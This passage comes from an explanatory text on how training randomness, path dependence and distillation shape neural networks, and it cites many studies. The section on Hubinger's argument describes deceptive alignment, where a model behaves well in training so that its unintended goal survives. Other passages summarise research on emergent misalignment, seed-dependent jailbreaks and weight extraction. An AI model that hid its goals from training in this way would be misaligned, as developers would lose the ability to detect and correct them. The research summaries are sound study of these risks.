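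Performance doesn't always converge, even in a very long run. The ten original populations of Bundy and colleagues had the same ancestor and environment, and all of them improved, but they reached very different levels of fitness, and the gaps widened over time.

The difficulty of the task also affects how much runs differ. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites programs that define what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. The researchers ran the search with five different seeds. The best programs from the five runs succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on the easy task and 87% to 100% on the medium task. On the hard task, two runs reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%. Someone who ran the search only once on the hard task could have concluded that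 the method worked fairly well or that it hardly worked at all.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, show that the number of runs can also change which method looks best. They compared three search strategies that use language models on five tasks, varying the number and length of runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. This can happen when a strategy's results vary widely between runs. Suppose strategy X always scores 60, while Y scores 90 in one run out of ten and 50 in the others. X has the better average, 60 against 54, but the best of forty Y runs will score 90 about 98.5% of the time. An engineer who can copy files needs only one good run, so she may prefer Y.

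### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies, which researchers have recently used to fine-tune language models, can give much more consistent scores. Instead of a population of separate candidates, an evolution strategy keeps one central set of weights. In each round it makes many randomly altered copies, scores them, and moves the central weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. In the version by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the rule is

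θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

where θ is the central list of weights, εₙ is the random change in copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a weight is 0.50, and random changes of +1, −1 and +0.5, each multiplied by 0.1, produce three copies with weights of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. If the copies score 6, 2 and 4, their relative scores are 1.22, −1.22 and 0. With α at 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2.44 / 3, or about 0.08, to 0.58. None of the copies had that value, and the algorithm discards all three, whereas a genetic algorithm would probably have kept the one with 0.60.

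The two methods also differ when the wall is straight ahead. A genetic algorithm can keep a candidate that turns right and drop an equally good one that turns left. In an evolution strategy, equal and opposite changes to the weight cancel out if they score the same, so the weight stays at zero until an uneven set of random changes pushes it one way. The direction is still random, but it depends on the whole set of changes rather than on one lucky candidate.

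Qiu and colleagues applied their evolution strategy to models with billions of weights, using only 30 altered copies in each round. The method is also useful when the score depends on a combination of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model on the relationship between its answer to a question and a second answer about its own knowledge.

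Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, with four runs at each of several settings. They compared their method with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and used KL divergence to measure how far each trained model's answers had moved from the original model's. The table shows the average and standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original |
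|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |
| GRPO, setting with the highest reward | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |

The rewards from the evolution strategy varied by less than 1% of their average, while the standard deviation for GRPO was between 0.038 and 0.062 across all settings. Four runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the gap is large. Qiu and colleagues think it arises because GRPO adds randomness at every token of an answer, whereas their method adds it once, to the weights, and then scores each copy with greedy decoding. They say this explanation still needs direct evidence.

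The evolution strategy's KL divergence from the original model varied by 26% to 35% of its average. Runs with almost the same reward had therefore moved different distances from that model, so they can't all have produced the same model. Qiu and colleagues did not compare the final weights. All their runs began with the same trained model, which already had most of what it needed, so the consistent rewards are weak evidence about controllers that evolve from random weights.

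## How far gradient-trained networks depend on their training path

Gradient descent produces different results from run to run, as genetic algorithms do, even though it calculates which way to move each weight instead of making random changes. Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if their random seeds differ, and they disagree on some inputs even when they score equally well.

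### Where chance comes in

A network usually starts with random weights. The program then shuffles the training examples and adjusts the weights after each small batch, so the order of the examples matters. Suppose a weight starts at 0, example A moves it halfway to 1, and example B moves it halfway to −1. Training on A and then B leaves the weight at −0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. Many programs also alter the examples at random, such as by flipping an image. The optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, may keep running averages of past adjustments. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists these averages among the ways earlier training affects later steps.

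Seeds fix these random choices but not the small variations in some GPU arithmetic. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that such variation changed one operation's output by only 0.003%. Engineers can turn the variation off, but training then runs about 15% slower.

In reinforcement learning, a controller's choices also determine what data it gets next. Suppose a robot can take a left-hand corridor, which earns a reward on 50% of attempts, or a right-hand one, which earns it on 60%. It tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the better average. In 20% of runs (0.5 × 0.4), the first try on the left is rewarded and the first try on the right isn't. The robot then goes left forever, because it never tries the right-hand corridor again and so can't learn that it is better. Engineers usually make such a robot explore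 at random occasionally, which helps but adds another source of chance.

### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
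| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The networks were right on about 90% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, two networks would have disagreed on about 19% of images. They actually disagreed on fewer, so they shared many of their mistakes.

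For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one comparison, the original network finished training with 90.0% accuracy and the altered one with 90.12%, but after three passes through the data their accuracies had differed by more than ten percentage points. The rows are so similar because any source of randomness that changes even one weight slightly seems to produce nearly the full amount of variation.

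When the network had no hidden layer, changing one bit didn't alter any of its predictions, but adding just one hidden layer made training unstable. A controller as simple as the two-wheeled robot's, with its sensors connected directly to its motors, might therefore come out almost the same every time if an engineer trained it by gradient descent on a fixed set of examples.

The one-weight robot that can turn either way at a wall straight ahead shows how a tiny difference can grow. If it should turn by 1, its error is (1 − w²)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. With a step size of one-eighth, gradient descent follows the rule

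new w = w + ½w(1 − w²)

If w starts at 0.001, it grows by about half at each step at first and reaches 0.9999 after 20 steps. If it starts at −0.001, it reaches −0.9999. The initial difference of 0.002 has grown to about 2, and the two robots turn opposite ways. But subtracting 0.002 from the first weight after 15 steps, when it has reached 0.42, would not change where it ends up.

### The straight line between two networks

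Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point at which a real network becomes committed in this way. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images. Then they tested networks on the straight line between the two results. If W₁ and W₂ are the finished lists of weights, a network on that line has the weights

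αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

where α is between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. If there is practically no barrier, the networks are linearly mode connected. In the one-weight example, the ends 1 and −1 have no error, but the midpoint has an error of 1, so the barrier is 1. Two runs that finished at 0.98 and 1.01 would have no barrier between them.

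When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, networks in the middle of the line between the two trained copies did no better than guessing for all but the smallest design they tested. The barrier disappeared for one small image network if they made the copies at least 3% of the way through training, and for a larger network with a harder task at 20%. After that point, chance no longer affected which low-error region the network ended up in. In two designs, they also gave the copies a full-length training run from the moment of copying and got the same result, so the barrier didn't disappear simply because later copies had less time to drift apart.

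If there is a barrier between the two networks, averaging them would fail, but they may still be in the same connected region of low error. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low error between networks trained from different starting weights.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller disturbance. They copied a network, changed one copy once, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point it took a disturbance about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce one. Putting the hidden units of the two networks in matching order didn't lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. Wider, shallower networks and a gentler start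 to training made runs more stable but didn't remove the sensitivity at the start.

Fine-tuning is usually more stable because the runs start from the same trained weights. Kwok and colleagues found exceptions in BERT, an early language model that engineers adapt to particular tasks. On two tasks, the version with the most previous training had the largest barriers.

Summers and Dinneen's experiments seem to conflict with these results. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced randomness, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when runs were random from the start. But networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual images, and Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them differed internally.

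### Equal scores on ordinary inputs

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic in which infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and recover after D days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and β and D can't be worked out separately from the case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 a day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 4.5%. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on its initial guess for D.

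D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. Any two networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Some increase in disagreement was to be expected, because the networks were right on only 26% of the unusual photographs.

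Ten networks for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning, also varied more in performance on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even larger gap in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same trained language model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

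McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. A model can do well on ordinary sentences by assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one, and some runs relied on this shortcut much more than others. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that used the shortcut and runs that used grammar lay in separate valleys. In this case, the barriers corresponded to a difference in behaviour that the ordinary test had missed.

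Some differences in score between seeds, though, arise only because a run happens to suit the particular questions in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar questions was 0.21, so most of the variation came from the choice of questions. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained networks.

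Those experiments began with trained language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs from scratch, ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, except for two runs of the largest model whose training error suddenly jumped. But agreement on individual answers had a κ of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of four-choice questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. These models are tiny by current standards and got many questions wrong, so larger ones might agree more often.

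### Seeds and safety

Whether a model refuses a dangerous request can also depend on a seed, but this may be the seed used to sample its words rather than the one used in training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing only the sampling seed flipped a model's decision to refuse or comply, with an average flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1. The weights stayed the same, so this isn't evidence about training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a separate finding that a model's overall harmfulness can shift with the seed of a harmless fine-tuning run.

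Researchers have also compared training seeds in studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models, 11 of them with two seeds. Of those 11, two showed the effect with both seeds, six with neither, and three with only one.

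The three inconsistent models are weaker evidence of seed dependence than they might seem, because in each of them both seeds shifted the model in the same direction, though only one shift was statistically significant. For one Llama model, the shifts were 0.99 and 2.06, and the smaller one narrowly missed significance. Two seeds are also far too few to measure how much the effect varies.

### The case for convergence

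Other evidence suggests that networks become more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks' internal representations (the lists of numbers they produce for each input) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compare this model to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. They survey many examples of increasing similarity and show that, as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar.

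*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the measure checks whether two models place similar inputs close together. For example, a researcher could find the ten nearest neighbours of an image in a vision model and of its caption in a language model. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 0.4. The measure doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, so it can detect similarity that comparing weights would miss.

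If the hypothesis is right, much of what a network learns depends on the world rather than its seed. Critics dispute both the measurements and the explanation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this to mean that part of the measured similarity may come from chance correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better-performing networks have more similar representations only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation.

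Even strong convergence wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour on rare inputs. A similarity score is an average, so rare inputs hardly affect it. Suppose two controllers have matching representations for all but 10 of 10,000 readings, and those 10 come from glass doors. The score would be 0.999, but one robot might drive into every glass door. Similar representations can also lead to different answers on ordinary questions. In the models studied by van der Wal and colleagues, word representations stayed similar across seeds, but the models often chose different answers.

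### Hubinger's argument about goals

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks what path dependence would mean for a model's goals. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, but it behaves well in training because it has worked out that they would otherwise change that goal. During training, it would look the same as a model with the intended goal, so which one the developers get depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Hubinger thinks these biases are poorly understood, so he considers both high and low path dependence.

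If path dependence is high, what the model does outside training depends heavily on the route that training took. Deception could then arise in this order:

1. Early in training, the model acquires a proxy, a goal that only roughly matches the intended one.
2. It goes on learning about the world, including the fact that it is in training.
3. It works out that behaving well in training will protect its goal from change.
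4. Its behaviour now scores well, so training has little left to correct and the wrong goal survives.

The order matters because the same data could have produced an aligned model if training had corrected the goal before the model understood its situation.

If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever path it takes, and general biases, such as one towards simplicity, determine which model that is. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarises the argument that deceptive models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones, so a simplicity bias would favour them. However, a deceptive model still has to represent the intended goal to act as if it had that goal, which may cancel out much of its advantage in simplicity. The summary calls the claims "somewhat speculative".

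The available experiments test only one part of Hubinger's argument, whether the order of training can matter. The closest to his question is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which agents learned one goal and then another. When the goals shared a feature, such as a colour or shape, swapping the order could significantly change what the agents valued at the end, and values from early training tended to persist. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

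*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) tested whether later training erases differences caused by the order of earlier training. Two networks with identical starting weights went through the same two phases in opposite orders, then trained for a long period on the same final data. Their behaviour became similar, but their internal representations remained different until the experiment ended. More training might remove those differences, and they might not affect behaviour on new inputs.

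LeDoux (2026) reports a more extreme result in *The Order Is The Message*, using networks trained on arithmetic with remainders. With ordinary random shuffling, accuracy on new problems was 0.30% after 5,000 passes through the data. With the same examples in either of two fixed orders, accuracy reached 99.5% in under 700 passes. LeDoux chose those orders for their structure, so although the result shows how much information an order can carry, two random shuffles would probably differ far less.

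There is also evidence for low path dependence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), how misaligned a model became depended mostly on how well it had learned the harmful training data, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same valley, in which case the schedules were too similar to test path dependence properly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, which would mean that the earlier training had left little trace, but the results turned out to depend on superficial features of the data.

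The content of earlier training can matter as well as its order. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks to vary how much misaligned behaviour a model saw before its main fine-tuning. On a hard task, more exposure made the later misalignment spread further to other tasks, with the ratio of spread to strength on the original task rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also found that the training data mattered. When the experimenters took the internal pattern linked to misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical data, the medical model became more misaligned. Earlier researchers had reported that models misaligned by different data shared almost the same pattern, which implied that removing it should make any of them less misaligned.

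## Copying behaviour by imitation

If an engineer loses a controller's weight file but the original robot still works, she can train a new controller to imitate the old one. Training again from scratch would produce a different controller. A thief who can query a model but can't see its weights must also copy it by imitation, as must the owner of a mortal computation, whose weights are useless on any other unit.

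### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the outputs are actions, engineers usually call it behaviour cloning. The procedure is much the same:

1. Collect inputs, such as the sensor readings from a day of driving.
2. Record what the teacher outputs for each one.
3. Train a student to give the same outputs for the same inputs.
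4. Measure fidelity on inputs that the student did not train on.

The student can have a different design from the teacher and run on different hardware. For example, an engineer could train an analogue chip on the recorded outputs of a digital controller.

Probabilities give the student more information than a bare choice. Suppose a controller scores left, straight and right at 4, 2 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A record of its choice would contain only "left", but the probabilities also show that straight is a much better second choice than right. Engineers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature to make such differences more visible. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the error that the student then minimises:

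loss = −τ² Σ pⱼ log qⱼ

Here τ is the temperature, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for option j. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

### How closely students match

Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network for reading handwritten digits into a student of the same design. With enough training images, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. When they applied the same procedure to a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights.

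More training images helped only a little. The main obstacle was that the student didn't match the teacher even on the images it had trained on. When the researchers altered those images heavily at random, agreement on them fell to about 60%. In a simpler test with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

Starting the student closer to the teacher's final weights greatly improved the match, but only if it started close enough. A student that started a quarter of the way from random weights to those final weights still matched the teacher poorly, while one that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. Giving the student the teacher's *initial* random weights had no effect, with 77.1% agreement on test images against 77.2% without them. This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that which low-error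 region a network will end up in is settled only after some training.

Some of the agreement between a teacher and its student would occur without copying, because two good networks will both be right on many images. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by comparing the teacher with students of a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

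Chance in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues found the 93% agreement on ordinary test images by repeatedly training students on one model's labels for small pictures of clothing. Giving the students the same starting weights and data order as the original raised agreement only from 93.4% to 93.7%, so small variations in GPU arithmetic were enough to change about one answer in 16. Agreement was lower on pictures altered to fool the network, at 67.1% with different seeds and 73.6% with the same seeds.

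A thief who only wants a model that works can get one with few queries. In another experiment, the thief had 50,000 unlabelled photographs and queried the victim's model on 250 of them. The thief's model classified 88% of test images correctly, compared with about 96% for the victim's. With 4,000 queries, it classified 93.3% correctly and gave the same answer as the victim's on 94.0%.

### Working out the weights from the answers

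For some small networks, a thief can calculate the weights rather than just imitate the network's behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues showed how to do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive. Each unit leaves a kink in the network's output where it switches on or off.

For example, suppose the sensors in the small steering network with hidden units P and Q can give any reading, and the thief holds the left one at 1 while raising the right one from 0. At first, the steering falls by 0.16 for each unit of the right reading. When that reading passes 1/3, Q switches on and the slope steepens to −0.70, a change of −0.54. Varying the left reading around the same point gives a change in slope of +0.18. The ratio of 0.18 to −0.54 is −1 to 3, the same as the ratio of Q's incoming weights, −0.3 and 0.9.

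The thief can't find the sizes of these weights, but he doesn't need to, because rescaling a unit leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. He also has to work out which side of the kink the unit is active on. Once he has done this for every hidden unit, he can solve for the outgoing weights with ordinary algebra.

The attack assumes that the thief sees the network's raw scores to 64-bit precision and that the network has more inputs than hidden units. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some networks are impractical to extract because they respond to only a tiny share of possible inputs. If each input can take 256 values, extracting a network with 12 hidden units could require around 256⁴ (four billion) queries in the worst case. A student trained on ordinary inputs would almost certainly miss such a response too.

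### When a mistake changes the next input

A controller is harder to imitate than an image classifier because its mistakes change its later inputs. If a student has a 1% chance of deviating from its teacher at each step, independently of the other steps, it follows the teacher through 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A deviation may do no harm if the student can recover. But it may also take the student somewhere the teacher never went, where the training data contains no example of what to do. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can cause:

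student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε

T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the student's average chance of choosing a different action from the teacher in the situations that the *teacher* encounters. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake can add at most 1 to the cost of each of the T steps, and the expected extra cost is at most T²ε.

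The bound allows for the worst case, in which nobody can recover from a mistake. Suppose a robot on a cliff path has a 0.1% chance of stepping off at each step, and pays 1 for that step and every step after it. Over 100 steps the average cost is 4.9, and over 200 steps it is 18.8, so doubling the length of the path nearly quadruples the cost. (The bound gives 10 and 40.)

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger. The teacher drives first, and the engineer trains a student on a recording of its driving. Then the student drives, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The engineer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new student on all of them, and repeats.

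If the student then has an average chance ε of deviating in the situations *it* reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u at 5, T at 100 and ε at 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5. Asking the teacher helps only where the teacher can recover from the student's mistake. On the cliff path, u can be as large as T, so the new bound is no better than the old one.

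Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human demonstrated how to steer. Students trained only on the human's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help, because they were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the student never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a student trained only on its play often got stuck right up against them. Students trained with DAgger learned to get free.

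DAgger requires a teacher that still works, because an engineer has to feed it the student's sensor readings and record its responses. She can do this with a digital controller, or with an analogue one that hasn't failed yet. If she has only a log of the old robot's behaviour, she can't find out what it would have done in situations the log doesn't cover.

Counting mistakes doesn't work for controllers that output motor speeds, because a student almost never outputs exactly the same speed as its teacher. The important question is whether small differences grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 0.001 becomes nearly 14 after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks of this kind, the error of simple cloning methods grows exponentially with the length of the run, and that longer demonstrations don't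 help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the student choose several actions at a time, and exploring deliberately while collecting the training data.

### Language models on unfamiliar questions

A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so a student can also drift into text that its teacher would never have written. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much more the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities differ when the student wrote the preceding text. On-policy distillation deals with this much as DAgger does. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

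Even so, what a student learns may not carry over well to new kinds of question. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train students to answer questions about charts, with 300 examples from one dataset, then tested them on two other sets of chart questions.

| Test set | Student before distillation | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | 25.8% | 28.5% | 41.2% |
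| ChartQAPro | 27.6% | 31.7% | 40.6% |

The students closed less than a third of the gap on either set. These accuracies also limit fidelity, since models that score 28.5% and 41.2% must disagree on at least 12.7% of the questions.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer copy. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%. But on mathematical problems, they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how often it agreed with its teacher. Students that performed well also didn't always reproduce the teacher's reasoning. However, they measured similarity in reasoning by overlap in wording, so a student that reasoned the same way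 in different words would have scored poorly.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, the students that gained most from distillation on small datasets also tended to match their teachers more closely, although none matched perfectly.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses, because agreement on the next token covers only one step of a response.

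### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Imitation can also copy things that nobody meant to copy. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
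2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In a smaller open model, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

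Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Suppose a single weight w affects both the numbers and the animals a model chooses, with a number score of 2w and a cat score of 3w. In the original model w is 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. Training the teacher to choose cats more often raises w to 1.2 and the scores to 2.4 and 3.6. A student that starts from the original model and is trained to produce a number score of 2.4 also ends up with w at 1.2, which raises its cat score to 3.6. In a model with a different start, separate weights might control the two scores, and the same training would not change the cat score. Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a mathematical analysis and experiments in which the preference did not pass between models that had started differently.

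Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point strengthens transfer in some models but isn't necessary for it. They used small Pythia models, including several that van der Wal and colleagues had trained from different seeds. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student, and how much it typically rose in those cases.

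| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect in the last row is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely have produced more than 586 such runs; there were 5,010. In a second family of models, OLMo, transfer was again strongest within a single model, but sharing the starting weights helped less than sharing the training data.

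Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of adding a small adapter. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the instructions were missing, close to the original 9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights, but in a much smaller model, so both results may be right for the models tested.

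Checking the training data for references to the trait is not enough to prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. In the Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo they passed on 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers probably mattered more there.

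Sharing a starting point with the teacher helped the student in the subliminal learning experiments but not in those of Stanton and colleagues, probably because the subliminal learning student was already close to its teacher. It usually starts as a fully trained model that differs from the teacher only by an instruction or some fine-tuning. Stanton and colleagues' student shared only random initial weights with its teacher and had to learn everything else.

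An engineer who wants a faithful copy should therefore start the student as close as possible to the teacher's final weights, but the student is then also more likely to pick up behaviour she didn't intend to copy. Starting from an unrelated model reduces this risk, but makes the student differ more from the teacher on unfamiliar inputs. None of these studies tested robot controllers, so it is unknown how strongly an evolved controller would pass on unintended behaviour.

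## Copies after deployment: further learning, testing and shared failures

Copies of one weight file start out identical, but many controllers keep learning or collecting information after deployment. If their experiences differ, the copies will start to behave differently.

### What can change in a copy

Suppose two robots receive the same file, in which one weight is 0.5. After every turn, the program moves that weight a tenth of the way towards the value that would have worked best. One robot works in wide corridors, where the best value is 0.4, and the other in narrow ones, where it is 0.8. After ten turns their weights are 0.435 and 0.695.

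Copies can also diverge while their weights stay the same, because a controller's behaviour may depend on other information.

| What changes | Example | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 becomes 0.435 | Reload the original file |
| Stored memory | A map of the building, or notes on earlier conversations | Delete it, or restore a saved version |
| Momentary state | A half-finished task, or signals circulating in a network with feedback | Restart from a standard starting state |

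An engineer who wants an exact copy of a controller that has been working for a month needs its memory as well as its weights, and also its momentary state if the copy must continue from the same moment. Comparing weight files wouldn't reveal a different map or an unfinished task. Resetting the weights or memory erases anything useful the robot has learned.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 two-armed robots, in which the software's response to a fault depends on what information the failed part holds. The program that runs a robot holds only the current attempt at the task, so the software discards the attempt and restarts the program. The servers that choose the robots' actions hold a replaceable copy of the policy. The training servers also hold the optimiser's records, which take hours to build up, so they save their state regularly.

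A restart can go wrong if some of the old state survives. For example, an action that a server computed before the crash may arrive after the restart and move the robot based on a situation that no longer exists. The restarted program therefore discards any reply that was requested before the restart. A software reset doesn't repair a broken part or put the objects back on the table, so people still have to do that.

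### Averaging what the copies have learned

Copies that learn separately can pool their results without sharing their raw data. In federated learning, each copy trains on its own experience and sends the changes in its weights to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the result back to every copy:

new w = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

Here w is the shared list of weights and uₙ is the change that copy n made to it. Suppose learning about glass doors raised one robot's first weight by 0.2, and learning about ramps raised another robot's second weight by 0.4. The average adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second. Both robots now have some of what the other learned, but each change is half its original size. Among 100 robots, a change made by only one of them would shrink to a hundredth of its size, so averaging works best when many copies learn the same thing or the process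 repeats many times.

If each copy starts from the same weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the same amount of data, the average of their steps is exactly the step a single copy would have taken on all the data combined. After several separate steps, this is only approximately true, because each copy calculates its later steps from different weights.

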